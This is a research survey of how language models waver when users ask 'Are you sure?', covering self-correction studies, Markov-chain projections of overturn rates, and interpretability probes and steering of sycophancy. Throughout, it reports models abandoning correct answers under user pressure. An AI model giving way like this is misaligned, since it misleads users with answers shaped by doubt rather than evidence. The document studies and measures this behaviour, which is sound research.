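In response to a CommonSenseQA question about where you can find a snake in tall grass, GPT-3.5 correctly chooses "field". When told to find problems with its answer, it points out that snakes also live in forests and near water, and when told to improve the answer, it switches to "tropical forest". With the neutral prompts, it confirms that the question mentions tall grass and stays with "field".

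On CommonSenseQA as a whole, GPT-3.5's initial accuracy was 75.9%. It fell to 66.3% with the original prompts and 72.6% with the balanced ones, but was 76.0% with the neutral ones. GPT-4-Turbo followed the same pattern, starting at 84.1% and scoring 73.6% with the original prompts, 82.8% with the balanced ones and 84.6% with the neutral ones. Across all six tests, the neutral prompts raised the average accuracy of the four main models by 0.6 to 1.1 points.

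The paper's explanation for the losses is that a loaded prompt may make the model change some answers it would otherwise have kept, whether or not they are right. Since most of the answers are right, most of these extra changes turn a right answer into a wrong one.

The argument for temperature 0 is that random sampling can make a model misjudge its own answer. If the model gives its verdict before its reasons, as GPT-3.5 tended to do, sampling can produce the wrong verdict, and the reasons that follow will then support it. GPT-4-Turbo tended to give its reasons first, which makes the verdict less random. Raising the temperature harmed self-correction in GPT-3.5 but had little effect on GPT-4-Turbo.

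Other results confirm that setting the temperature to 0 does not stop models from abandoning right answers. The losses with the original prompts in this comparison all occurred at temperature 0. Xie and colleagues saw no clear pattern when they varied the temperature. ChatGPT overturned 69.7% of its right StrategyQA answers at temperature 0, 67.0% at 0.5 and 69.8% at 1, while Google's PaLM2-Bison overturned 60.9% at 0, 6.1% at 0.4 and 27.6% at 1.

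The evidence on wording supports the reply more strongly, but the prompts have to be carefully neutral. Huang and colleagues also tried a mild request at temperature 0, asking the model to verify whether its answer was correct and explain. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell from 84.0% to 81.5%, a loss of five questions in a sample of 200, and Llama-2-70B's fell from 64.0% to 24.0%. The request contains the word "correct", so it resembles the balanced prompts more than the neutral ones, but that one word is unlikely to account for a 40-point loss.

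The BoolQ losses are consistent with the reply, because the BoolQ tests didn't meet its conditions. "Are you sure?" implies doubt, and the Yes/No format left no room for reasoning. The researchers predicted a loss when a model doesn't reason before giving either its first answer or its verdict, and they measured a 0.6-point loss on CommonSenseQA. GPT-3.5-turbo's loss on BoolQ was much larger, at 12.1 points, so the expression of doubt probably contributed.

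Some of the reported gains may also come from poor first answers. On grade-school math, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B initially scored 74.5%, below the much smaller 3B version's 85.2%. The 14B model's score rose to 88.6% after self-correction with neutral prompts, so it could evidently solve more of the problems than its first answers showed.

Huang and colleagues showed that a weak initial prompt can make self-correction appear to improve answers. On a task where the model must write sentences containing a given list of words, self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they moved the full instructions into the initial prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

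Neutral prompts at temperature 0 therefore seem to prevent most of the damage and produce a small net gain. This is useful to someone designing an automated review step, but less useful to a person who tells the model they doubt its answer.

### Counterarguments without social pressure

A user's challenge can both give a reason to reconsider and signal that someone disagrees. *Who Flips?* separates the two by showing the model an argument without attributing it to a person. In one session, the model is told to write an argument of one, three, five or ten sentences for a wrong option and to attack all the other options. In a fresh session, the model answers the question. If it is right, it sees the argument, introduced only as reasoning that supports another choice, and answers again.

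The researchers tested the models on 2,052 four-option questions from MMLU, with the temperature set to 0 and reasoning modes switched off. The table shows the share of initially correct answers that each model abandoned, first when given an anonymous argument and then when given the same argument with a note saying that the model had written it in an earlier session.

| Model | Anonymous argument (%) | Attributed to the model itself (%) |
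|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5 | 20.3 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 23.0 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4 | 30.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3 | 54.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3 | 83.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.8 | 80.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3 | 97.8 |

Larger Qwen models gave way less often, but size doesn't predict stability across families. Llama-3.3-70B abandoned nearly twice as many right answers as Qwen3.5-9B.

Attributing the argument to the model itself increased the rate for all seven models, by 7.1 points on average. This may matter for wavering because, after a reversal in a long conversation, the input contains the model's own earlier argument for the other answer, and the result suggests that models give their own arguments extra weight. If the script allows only "Yes" or "No", the input would contain the earlier answer but no argument for it, so the effect could be weaker.

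A counterargument is a stronger challenge than a bare request to reconsider. After "Are you sure?", a model answering a four-option question has to find an alternative itself. A counterargument provides one, with reasons for it and against the model's answer. It also appears to be evidence, and a good argument may justify changing the answer, whereas a bare request gives no reason to. In this experiment, the argument always supports a wrong option, so the rates measure how well a model resists misleading evidence.

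Longer arguments were only slightly more effective on average. Across the seven models, one-sentence arguments overturned 48.4% of right answers and ten-sentence arguments overturned 50.2%. The two smaller Qwen models were exceptions, changing their right answers about ten percentage points more often when given the longest arguments. For the other models, naming another option with a brief justification may account for most of the effect. The BoolQ results support this, since suggesting an answer without any reasons raised Llama-3.1-8B's overturn rate from 58.8% to 93.8%.

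*Who Flips?* has no condition in which models are asked to reconsider without being given an argument, so it can't show how much the arguments add. The prompt also applies some pressure, since it begins with "However" and ends with a question about what the correct answer is "given this new reasoning", which could suggest that the answer ought to change.

How often models changed their answers also depended on the subject. They abandoned 80.8% of their correct answers on moral disputes but 20.9% on elementary mathematics. Eight of the ten most stable subjects were in science, technology or mathematics, where a model can often check an argument by working through the problem again.

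### Where a second look helps

A model that never changes its answers never corrects its mistakes, so a low rate of change does not by itself make a model reliable. *Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) presents a two-turn test that separates justified corrections from unjustified changes. Saadat and Nemzer gave four models 200 reasoning and math questions from LiveBench, a public test set, challenged their answers with "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!", and also asked for a numerical confidence rating. Some models gave up correct answers when challenged, while others strongly resisted, and initial accuracy alone did not explain the difference.

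If a change counts as justified whenever it replaces a wrong answer with a right one, some lucky guesses will count too. On tasks where a model can check its answer, a correction is better evidence that it has found a real mistake.

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) compared such tasks with others at temperature 0. Answers were easiest to check in SAT, where the model must assign true or false to variables so that a logical formula holds. Finding an assignment can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the formula clause by clause. The paper also used BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

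They report each kind of change as a share of all questions. The overturn rates below are recalculated as percentages of the initially right answers, and the correction rates as percentages of the initially wrong ones.

| Model | SAT: overturn / correction | BBEH multiple choice: overturn / correction | Humanity's Last Exam: overturn / correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6 / 50 | 35 / 12 | 63 / 10 |
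| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 / 74 | 38 / 20 | 77 / 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1 / 68 | 8 / 11 | 63 / 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1 / 58 | 23 / 27 | 52 / 19 |
| Gemini Pro (version 3; 2.5 for the last test) | 0 / 100 | 3 / 25 | 27 / 16 |

On SAT, the models kept almost all their right answers and corrected at least half of the wrong ones. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%. On the BBEH questions, the same model changed 38% of its right answers, and its accuracy fell by half a percentage point. How easily a model changes its answers therefore depends heavily on whether it has a way to test them.

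A request to reconsider lowered accuracy on BoolQ but raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score slightly on Humanity's Last Exam, where the model had far more wrong answers to correct than right answers to lose. It initially answered only 22 of 200 questions correctly. After the request, it got 17 of those wrong but corrected 22 of its 178 wrong answers, so its accuracy rose from 11.0% to 13.5%. Stav and colleagues found that this gain was not statistically significant. Many of the initial right answers may have been lucky guesses, and the new ones may be no better founded.

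Two other language models rated 23 BBEH tasks for how easy the answers are to check and how much reasoning they require. Tasks with higher ratings tended to show larger average gains from self-correction, with correlations of 0.65 for checkability and 0.54 for reasoning. Self-correction raised scores by 16.2 points on logic puzzles about who lives in which house and lowered them by 4.3 points on movie recommendations.

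The gain on SAT may not all come from reconsidering. The first prompt is only a request for an assignment that satisfies every clause, while the second includes instructions to check the clauses one by one. Moving those instructions into the first prompt, as Huang and colleagues did in their sentence-writing test, would show how much a separate request to reconsider adds.

When a task has no clear right answer, a model can revise almost every answer it gives. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue to help a partner pick out certain words. Two models were asked to review their clues and were allowed to keep them. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue 98.7% of the time, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Gemini 3 Pro changed its clue 38.4% of the time and scored higher afterwards.

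Gemini 3 Pro's results are the strongest evidence here that more capable models may hold their answers better. It overturned about 3% of its right answers on the BBEH multiple-choice questions and fewer than 1% on the BBEH questions without fixed options. But its review prompts were detailed and explicitly allowed it to find no errors, unlike a user asking "Are you sure?" GPT-5.1's 23.4% comes from a much harder challenge with its reasoning mode switched off. Neither model's results measure how often it would change an answer after a bare request in ordinary use.

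## What probability models say about repeated changes

A probability model can project what would happen after many requests from the overturn and correction rates after one. The simplest is a two-state Markov chain, in which each answer is either right or wrong and the chance of switching depends only on the current state.

*Correction and Corruption* (2026) uses the same two rates for various kinds of revision. It also cites separate work by Liu and Meng (2026) that puts those rates into a two-state model of repeated self-revision. The two tests described below come from He and colleagues and from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*.

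### The chain step by step

Let a(t) be the accuracy after round t, p the overturn rate and q the correction rate. After the next round, the right answers are the ones the model kept, which are a share 1 − p of a(t), plus the wrong ones it corrected, which are a share q of 1 − a(t):

$$a(t+1) = (1-p)\,a(t) + q\,(1-a(t))$$

Accuracy stops moving when the model overturns as many right answers as it corrects wrong ones, so that p·a = q(1 − a). Solving for a gives the stationary accuracy:

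$$a^* = \frac{q}{p+q}$$

Subtracting a* from both sides of the first equation shows that each round multiplies the distance from a* by the same number, α = 1 − p − q. After t rounds,

$$a(t) = a^* - \alpha^t\,(a^* - a(0))$$

For GPT-3.5-turbo on BoolQ, p was 0.340 and q was 0.523 after a single "Are you sure?", which gives a stationary accuracy of 60.6% and an α of 0.137. If these rates stayed fixed, accuracy would fall from 74.6% to 62.5% after one round and 60.9% after two, then barely change.

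The starting accuracy does not affect the final level. Accuracy falls whenever it starts above q/(p + q), which is equivalent to the condition in the previous section. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes this as a base-rate effect that is especially relevant to reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly.

The parameter α measures how strongly each answer depends on the previous one. When α = 1, the model never switches between right and wrong, and when α = 0, its next answer is equally likely to be right whether its current answer is right or wrong. When α is negative, the model is more likely to be right next time if it is wrong now than if it is right now, so its accuracy alternates above and below the stationary level.

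### How well the chain fits real accuracy curves

Yang and colleagues write the curve as

$$Acc_t = Upp - \alpha^t\,(Upp - Acc_0)$$

The two rates come from their earlier paper, *Confidence v.s. Critique*. The confidence level (CL) is 1 − p, and the critique score (CS) is q. Thus α = CL − CS = 1 − p − q and Upp = CS/(1 − CL + CS) = q/(p + q), so the formula is the same as the one above.

Upp stands for "upper bound", a name that fits only when accuracy rises towards it. When Llama-3-8B was asked "Are you sure?" about grade-school math problems, its accuracy started above Upp and fell to it.

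They estimated the rates from one round of revision and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The experiments covered eight models and eight datasets, though not every combination. They describe the predicted and actual curves as closely aligned and show them in graphs, but give no error figures. In another test, they artificially set Llama-3-8B's initial accuracy to values from 0% to 100%, and its accuracy ended at the same level each time, as the chain predicts.

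Two features of the experiment favor the theory. In each round the model saw only its latest answer, so it could not react to earlier reversals or to the number of requests, as it can in an ordinary conversation. The prompt also just repeated the question, without expressing doubt.

Extending a probability model from single questions to a whole dataset requires another assumption, that the average rates stay constant across rounds. Even if each question has its own fixed rates, the average overturn rate can drift, because the right answers most likely to change tend to leave the right group first, and those that remain are less likely to change. Yang and colleagues found that the averages for Llama-3-8B were nearly constant. In other experiments, this sorting could help explain why changes become rarer, as they did in Krishna's seven-step test of GPT-3.5.

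Yang and colleagues also state that α lies between 0 and 1, because a model should be more likely to end up right if it starts from a right answer. Zhang and colleagues' BoolQ results with the prompt "Are you sure?" contradict this. The overturn and correction rates in those results give an α of −0.28 for Llama-3-8B and −0.27 for Llama-3.1-8B. If the rates stayed fixed, asking Llama-3.1-8B the question three times would change its accuracy from 69.6% to 49%, then 55%, then 53%.

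In experiments by He and colleagues, the models could see the whole conversation, which is a harder test of the chain. The researchers estimated the rates from 80% of the questions and simulated accuracy on the other 20%. For "Think again" on MathQA, the simulated accuracy of the tenth answer was off by 0.38 percentage points for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.76 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. For "Are you sure?" with reworded questions, the simulated accuracy of the sixth answer was off by 0.11 points for GPT-4o and 3.99 for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

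They call these close matches. Some of the error is probably sampling noise, since only about 600 MathQA questions were left for testing. But Gemini's accuracy fell by at most 10.6 points under "Think again", so an error of 3.76 points is more than a third of the effect.

Stationary accuracy can also be far from any accuracy the experiment observed. Over ten answers, "Are you sure?" lowered Gemini's accuracy by five points, the smallest drop of the three messages. The projected stationary accuracy is 25.8%, 15.6 points below that of the first answer and the largest drop of the three. At the pace these figures imply, accuracy would take more than 60 rounds to come within one point of that level. Nobody has checked whether the rates would stay the same for that long.

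### Steady accuracy with changing answers

At the stationary level, the model still overturns right answers and corrects wrong ones, in equal numbers. The share of all answers that change in each round is

$$\text{change rate} = \frac{2pq}{p+q}$$

Two invented models show how much this can vary at the same accuracy:

| Overturn rate | Correction rate | Stationary accuracy | Answers changed per round | Changes in ten rounds |
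|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 67% | 13% | 1.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 67% | 53% | 5.3 |

Judged by their accuracy curves alone, both models would look equally stable once they had settled. Yang and colleagues suggest trying several prompts and choosing the one with the highest Upp, but that would not distinguish these two cases either.

The change rate can also be written as 2a*(1 − a*)(1 − α). For a given stationary accuracy, a lower α means more changes and, as long as α is between 0 and 1, makes accuracy settle faster. With a stationary accuracy of 67%, an α of 0.9 closes a tenth of the remaining gap per round and produces an average of 0.4 changes in ten rounds. An α of 0.2 closes 96% of the gap in two rounds but produces an average of 3.6 changes in ten. Accuracy that settles quickly can therefore mean that the model changes its answers often.

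The next table projects the single-request BoolQ rates over ten rounds, on the assumption that they stay fixed. These are calculations, not measurements.

| Model | α | Stationary accuracy (%) | Projected changes in ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.69 | 75 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 72 | 1.6 |
| o1-preview | 0.46 | 76 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.12 | 68 | 3.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.14 | 61 | 4.1 |
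| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.27 | 54 | 6.3 |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 would settle within five points of each other, but V3 would change its answers more than twice as often.

He and colleagues do not report how often answers changed, but their error scores allow a rough estimate. For Gemini under "Are you sure?", the average squared error of the chain's predictions was 0.023. Predicting a 40% chance of being right for every question would give an error of 0.24. The chain's predictions must therefore have depended on the model's previous answer, and the low error suggests that only about 2% of answers moved between right and wrong per turn.

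Under "Think again", the scores were 0.139 for Gemini and 0.193 for GPT-4.1-nano, which correspond to change rates of at least 17% and 26% per turn. GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy never fell by more than 5.7 points in that test, so if the estimate is right, far more answers were changing than the accuracy curve shows.

An average change rate can also hide differences between questions. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, keeps the same answer on 867 of them, and switches every round on the other 133. If half of the switching answers are right at any time and overall accuracy is 67%, the average rates are 0.1 and 0.2, as in the first row of the invented example. But the answers to 13% of the questions change ten times, and the rest never change. If every question had those average rates, only about one in 10,000 would have its answer change more than six times.

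For these reasons, a study of wavering has to record changes directly. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) does this for single revisions, reporting an answer-change rate separately from the wrong-to-right and right-to-wrong rates.

### Reports that accuracy converges

Some studies report that repeated self-correction stabilizes results, which seems to conflict with wavering. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Intrinsic Self-Correction Capability of LLMs*, ran five or ten rounds of self-correction on six tasks, using the small model Zephyr-7B for text and GPT-4 for tasks with images. Performance improved and then leveled off, typically after the first round for multiple-choice tasks and later for writing tasks, such as making a text less toxic.

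Answers can keep changing after accuracy levels off, but the level of accuracy limits how many can switch between right and wrong in each round. If accuracy holds at 95%, at most 5% of answers can go from right to wrong in a round and another 5% from wrong to right, for a total of 10%. If it holds at 60%, the total can reach 80%. Steady accuracy is therefore good evidence of steady answers when it is close to 100%, but not when it is near the middle of the scale.

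There are other reasons to think the models in this study settled. Liu and colleagues found that uncertainty generally fell over the rounds. Their instructions also stated a goal, such as "Please do not be biased or rely on stereotypes", instead of questioning the answer. The model therefore had the same target every time, whereas "Are you sure?" sets no target and gives it some reason to move away from its last answer. The study left out reasoning tasks because researchers dispute whether self-correction works on them.

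They also offer their own probability model, in which the instructions activate a "positive concept", such as fairness, that shapes the answer. Each further round multiplies this effect by a number below 1, so later instructions add less and less. The derivation treats the question, the instructions and the answers as independent of one another, which is implausible because the answers respond to the question. The prediction that the first instruction matters most still fits their results, but it is the opposite of what the GPT-3.5-turbo count implies.

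*KOR-Bench* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2024) tested self-correction on puzzles, ciphers and other tasks with newly invented rules. Accuracy improved by 10.36% on average over up to five rounds, with most of the gain in the first two. As in Yang and colleagues' experiments, the model saw only its previous response, here to save space in the context window.

The main text of the paper reports how many errors the models corrected but not how many right answers they overturned, and it does not state whether right answers were sent back at all. If only wrong answers were, the overturn rate is zero and the chain becomes

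$$a(t) = 1 - (1-q)^t\,(1-a(0))$$

If only wrong answers were sent back, accuracy could only rise, with smaller gains each round, as Ma and colleagues describe. In that case, each question could go from wrong to right only once, so the experiment could not have detected wavering. If right answers were sent back too, the result shows that more answers went from wrong to right than from right to wrong, but not how many times answers changed.

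### Testing the 81.3% figure

The chain can also show whether GPT-3.5-turbo's ten-round count could follow from its behavior after one request. The calculations below use figures from Zhang and colleagues, who do not make these comparisons themselves. The calculations assume that "more than 6 times" means seven or more, and that the first of the ten requests had the same effect as the single request.

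The count implies that answers changed at least 5.7 times per question on average, or in at least 57% of the ten rounds where they could change. The chain with fixed rates gives only 4.1 changes.

The average understates the difference. The next table shows what share of questions would change more than six times under various assumptions.

| Assumption | Ten opportunities | Nine opportunities |
|---|---|---|
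| Every question has the average single-request rates | 7% | 3% |
| A fair coin decides each answer | 17% | 9% |
| Each question has its own fixed rates, in the most favorable mix | 48% | 44% |
| Reported for GPT-3.5-turbo | 81.3% | 81.3% |

A model that picked each answer at random, without regard to its last one, would change its answer more than six times in at most 17% of conversations. That maximum applies when both answers are equally likely, because favoring one makes changes less frequent. GPT-3.5-turbo exceeded six changes in 81.3% of conversations, so it tended to give the opposite of its previous answer. If every round had the same independent chance of a change, that chance would have to be about 77% with ten opportunities to change, or 83% with nine.

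The third row allows for differences between questions. A model may be more likely to abandon its first answer on some questions than on others, and it may abandon the alternative more readily than the original. An extreme mix produces the most wavering while still changing only 39% of answers in the first round. On 46% of the questions, the model never leaves its first answer. On the other 54%, it leaves that answer 71% of the time and always returns to it one round later. Even with this mix, the answer would change more than six times on only 48% of questions.

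Change rates fixed at their first-round values therefore can't explain the count, however much they vary between questions. The model must have become more likely to change its answers as the conversation went on.

It must also have happened early. Even if the 81.3% includes every question whose answer changed in the first round, at least 42% of all questions had no change in that round and then seven or more changes in the next nine. That is about seven in ten of the questions with no change in the first round.

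Such a sharp turn is a reason to recheck the assumptions. If "more than 6" meant six or more, a fair coin would reach that threshold in 38% of conversations and the most favorable mix in 60%, so the conclusion would still hold.

The other assumption is less certain. Zhang and colleagues print two versions of "Are you sure?", one in the main text and a longer one in the appendix, and do not specify which they repeated in the ten-round conversations. Their other intrinsic prompt, the self-review, changed about as many of GPT-3.5-turbo's answers in one round as "Are you sure?" did (39% or 34%, depending on which of the paper's conflicting accuracy figures is used). Of their five prompts, only the one that combined a suggested answer with a self-review changed more than 57% of answers; it changed 65%. Repeating a prompt that always suggests the opposite answer could easily make a model alternate,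 but they describe the experiment as intrinsic self-correction, which would exclude such a prompt.

### Why later requests might have more effect

If the model copies the pattern of its earlier reversals, each switch makes the pattern clearer. This hypothesis would explain why the model switches so many times once it has started.

The copying hypothesis doesn't explain how the switching began. In most of these conversations the model kept its answer the first time, so the pattern it could copy was repeating the same answer. Krishna's results also fit the hypothesis poorly, since changes became rarer even though the conversations already contained reversals.

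Some support comes from the experiments in which the model could see only its latest answer. Yang and colleagues included GPT-3.5 Turbo and BoolQ in their experiments, and report that a curve with fixed rates fitted the model's accuracy well over five rounds. This would be expected if the earlier turns cause the rise, because the model couldn't see them. But their prompt expressed no doubt, and an accuracy curve is poor evidence of how often answers changed.

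Another possible explanation is that the effect of the requests accumulates. A user who asks "Are you sure?" again after the model has confirmed its answer seems to be dissatisfied with it, and each exchange puts more text between the original question and the model's next answer. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much each part of the input contributed to the second answer by removing it and measuring the effect. The request to reconsider was most often the largest contributor when the model had overturned a right answer, and the model's first answer was never the largest contributor when it had kept a right one. After one round, the latest request seems to influence the model more than its earlier answer does, which fits this explanation better than copying. However, the study measured only one round, when there was no alternation yet to copy.

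Neither effect needs to occur in every model. He and colleagues kept all earlier turns in the model's context, and a single pair of rates still tracked accuracy to within about four points in the cases they highlight.

Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by editing the transcripts, keeping every request but replacing the model's reversals with repeated answers before asking again. The model should then change its answer less often if it was copying the alternation, and about as often as before if the repeated requests were responsible.

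## Measurements inside the model

Researchers who have a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) can record what it computes while producing each answer. Most of this work uses Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma models because their weights are published. OpenAI has not published the weights of GPT-3.5-turbo, so there are no such measurements for that model, which is the one with the published ten-round count.

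### Layers and the tuned lens

A language model processes its input in a series of layers. Each token starts as a long list of numbers, and each layer adjusts that list, partly using information from earlier tokens. The list after a given layer is called the token's hidden state at that layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary and uses those scores to choose the next token.

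A researcher can apply the same conversion to an earlier hidden state to see which answer the model favors partway through. This method, the logit lens, works poorly in early layers, whose hidden states are not yet in the format that the conversion needs. The tuned lens therefore adds a correction learned separately for each layer. Zhang and colleagues write the result for layer ℓ as

$$CS_\ell = W_U \cdot \text{LayerNorm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

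Here h is the hidden state, A and b are the learned correction, LayerNorm is a standard rescaling step, and W_U is the model's own conversion into scores. Zhang and colleagues subtract the score of the incorrect answer to a BoolQ question from the score of the correct one. A positive difference means the provisional answer is right, and they interpret a larger difference as more confidence. The formula gives raw scores, but their graphs show differences in probability between −1 and 1, so they presumably converted the scores to probabilities first.

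### Provisional answers in three Llama models

Zhang and colleagues applied the tuned lens to Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In one example they show, the curves for the first answer and for the answer after "Are you sure?" look alike up to layer 16 of 32. The first-answer curve then stays positive and climbs unevenly, while the other fluctuates around zero and ends on the wrong answer.

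Across the three models, provisional answers changed with an average frequency of 14.1% after the request to reconsider, compared with 8.3% during the first answer. Zhang and colleagues call these changes internal answer wavering. They don't define the frequency, but it is probably the share of layer-to-layer steps at which the provisional answer switches between right and wrong. With 31 steps, that would be about 4.4 switches after the request and 2.6 before it.

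Some of these switches may mean nothing. Zhang and colleagues note that layers below 15 give no meaningful answers even with the tuned lens, and they don't state whether the switch frequency includes those layers. A move from just above zero to just below it also counts the same as a complete reversal.

The 14.1% figure covers all requests to reconsider, whether or not the model changed its answer. Separate figures for kept and changed answers would show whether internal wavering is associated with abandoning a correct answer. The comparison also doesn't control for the length of the second input, which contains an earlier answer and a follow-up message as well as the question. Asking the question again without a challenge would show how much of the increase comes from "Are you sure?"

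Internal wavering also differs from wavering over a conversation. The model runs through all its layers for every token it generates, so the switches happen within a single answer. A model could switch five times between layers and still end on "Yes" in all ten rounds, or it could answer "Yes" in one round and "No" in the next without switching between layers in either. Zhang and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT models waver internally too, but describe this as a hypothesis without experimental support.

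### "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong"

Zhang and colleagues also compared the provisional answers that followed two different challenges. They used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. For distributions P and Q with average M, it is

$$D_{JS}(P \| Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \ln\frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

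The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical. With natural logarithms, it reaches its maximum of about 0.69 if "Yes" has a probability of 100% in one distribution and "No" has a probability of 100% in the other.

They calculated the divergence for every BoolQ question at each layer from 15 up, then averaged the results. For Llama-3-8B, the divergence between "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong" was 0.0186, and between "Are you sure?" and the first answer it was 0.1074. They conclude that asking this model "Are you sure?" amounts to implying that its answer is wrong. They give no separate values for the other two Llama models.

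A value of 0.0186 is small on this scale, but the favored answer can still differ between the two prompts. For example, if the right answer has a probability of 40% under one prompt and 60% under the other, the favored answer changes but the divergence is only about 0.02. The same average could also arise if the two distributions were identical 97% of the time and complete opposites the other 3%.

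A low divergence doesn't show that the model interprets the two messages in the same way, either. The measure compares only the probabilities of two answers, and different computations can produce the same probabilities. The two inputs also share the question, the first answer and the words "Think and answer again". Of these, only the question is present when the model first answers. This difference alone could make the divergence lower in the first comparison than in the second. A neutral follow-up, such as "Please answer again", would be a better baseline.

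Llama-3-8B's behavior agrees with the measurement, since its overturn rate was almost the same after either message. But o1-preview's rate was nearly twice as high after "You are wrong" as after the other message, so the two messages are not equivalent for every model.

### Which part of the input moves the answer

Zhang and colleagues' second method, Prompt Attribution and Contribution Tracking (PACT), replaces one piece of the input with blank space, runs the model again and measures the change in the log probability of its answer. It doesn't need the model's hidden states, so it works on GPT-4o, for which OpenAI's API returns the log probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens. For ChatGPT models, it works only with one-token answers such as "Yes" or "No".

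They print the formula for a piece x_i of the input x and an answer y as

$$PACT(x_i, y) = LP(x \setminus \{x_i\}, y) - LP(x, y)$$

By this measure, the refinement prompt was most often the largest contributor when the model had overturned a right answer. In one such GPT-4o example, every token of the refinement prompt contributed positively, compared with 4 of the 10 tokens in the question. In an example where the model kept its answer, 10 of the 11 tokens in the question and 4 of the 9 in the refinement prompt contributed positively. Zhang and colleagues relate this to recency bias, a tendency for text near the end of the input to have more influence.

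However, the sign in the formula doesn't match this reading. Suppose the model gives "No" a probability of 80% with the full input and 20% without the refinement prompt. The prompt supports "No", but the formula gives the prompt a value of ln 0.2 − ln 0.8, or about −1.39. The formula therefore gives a negative value to a part of the input that supports the answer, while the figures describe greener tokens as making a "more positive contribution".

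The most likely explanation is that the formula was printed with its sign reversed. If Zhang and colleagues had used it as printed and picked the highest value, the refinement prompt would be the part that most discouraged the switch to the wrong answer, which is implausible. But another of their results fits the printed version better. When the model kept its first answer, that answer was never the top contributor, which they take as a sign that models don't rely on their earlier success. The printed sign would explain this, because an answer already in the conversation probably supports its own repetition and so would get a low value. Their public code could settle the question. Until someone checks it, the result is weak evidence that repeated requests drive the changes.

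Removing text is an intervention, so it can show that a piece of the input affects the answer. It can also create odd inputs. Without the refinement prompt, the conversation ends on the model's own answer, and without the first answer, the user asks the model to reconsider an answer that isn't there. PACT doesn't show how the text produces its effect inside the model.

### Predicting a change before it happens

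He and colleagues tested whether the hidden states of Gemma 3 4B could be used to predict changes in its answers to MathQA questions. They recorded the hidden state of the last input token at every layer and trained linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, to predict whether the model would change its answer in that turn. They trained the probes on 80% of the examples and tested them on the rest. The model changed its answer in half of the examples, so guessing would be right half the time.

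Under "Think again", the probe's score rose from 0.50 at layer 0 to 0.89 at layer 3, then stayed between 0.88 and 0.89 through layer 25. Under "You are wrong", it peaked at 0.58 at layer 5, then varied between 0.51 and 0.55, close to chance. He and colleagues call the score a predicted probability in the figure but accuracy in the methods. Accuracy makes more sense, because an average predicted probability of 0.89 would be far too high for a test set in which half the answers changed.

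A score of 0.89 is high, but such an early rise suggests that the probe may be picking up something simple. The test pools turns from different points in the conversation. If changes are more common in some turns than others, the number of turns so far would help predict them, and the letter of the previous answer might help too. The probe could also learn which questions are hard. A probe that relied on any of these cues would still be useful as a warning, which is the use He and colleagues propose, but it would not show how the model comes to change its answer. The results cover one model and one dataset and have no error bars.

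Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, show that a probe can be misleading. They challenged the answers that Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B gave to trivia questions, then looked for a direction in the hidden states that separated abandoned answers from kept ones. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen abandoned answer ranks above a randomly chosen kept one, where 0.5 is chance.

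In a pilot with 52 conversations about 13 questions, the score was 0.81 on the data used to find the direction, but only 0.53 when entire questions were held out for testing. With more data, the held-out scores were 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama, well below the 0.70 set in advance as the minimum for a usable signal. The same procedure perfectly detected whether the input contained a challenge, so it could find a strong signal where there was one.

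He and colleagues did use separate test data, so they didn't clearly make this error. But they don't state whether they kept all the turns about one question on the same side of the split. If they didn't, the probe could score well by recognizing questions from the training data. Aamir and Bin Adil also compared kept and abandoned answers to the same question, so a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting how hard the question was. Their result applies to two very small models, and they point out that larger models or other parts of the network may still contain a usable signal.

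### Changing the internal states

Even an accurate probe may detect something that doesn't affect the model's answer. To test whether it does, researchers have to alter the internal state and see whether the answer changes.

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, challenged models' answers with the message "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" They trained probes on each model's hidden states, attention heads (components that move information between tokens) and MLP blocks (which process each token separately). They then shifted the model's internal values away from the direction that each probe associated with giving way. The table shows overturn rates on TruthfulQA, in percent.

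| Intervention | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| Attention heads, learned direction | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| Attention heads, random direction | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| MLP blocks, learned direction | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Hidden states, learned direction | 41.2 | 44.2 |

The hidden-state probe reached 99.6% accuracy on Gemma, but steering the model with it did not lower the overturn rate. This is evidence that a signal can predict a change in the answer without being useful for controlling it.

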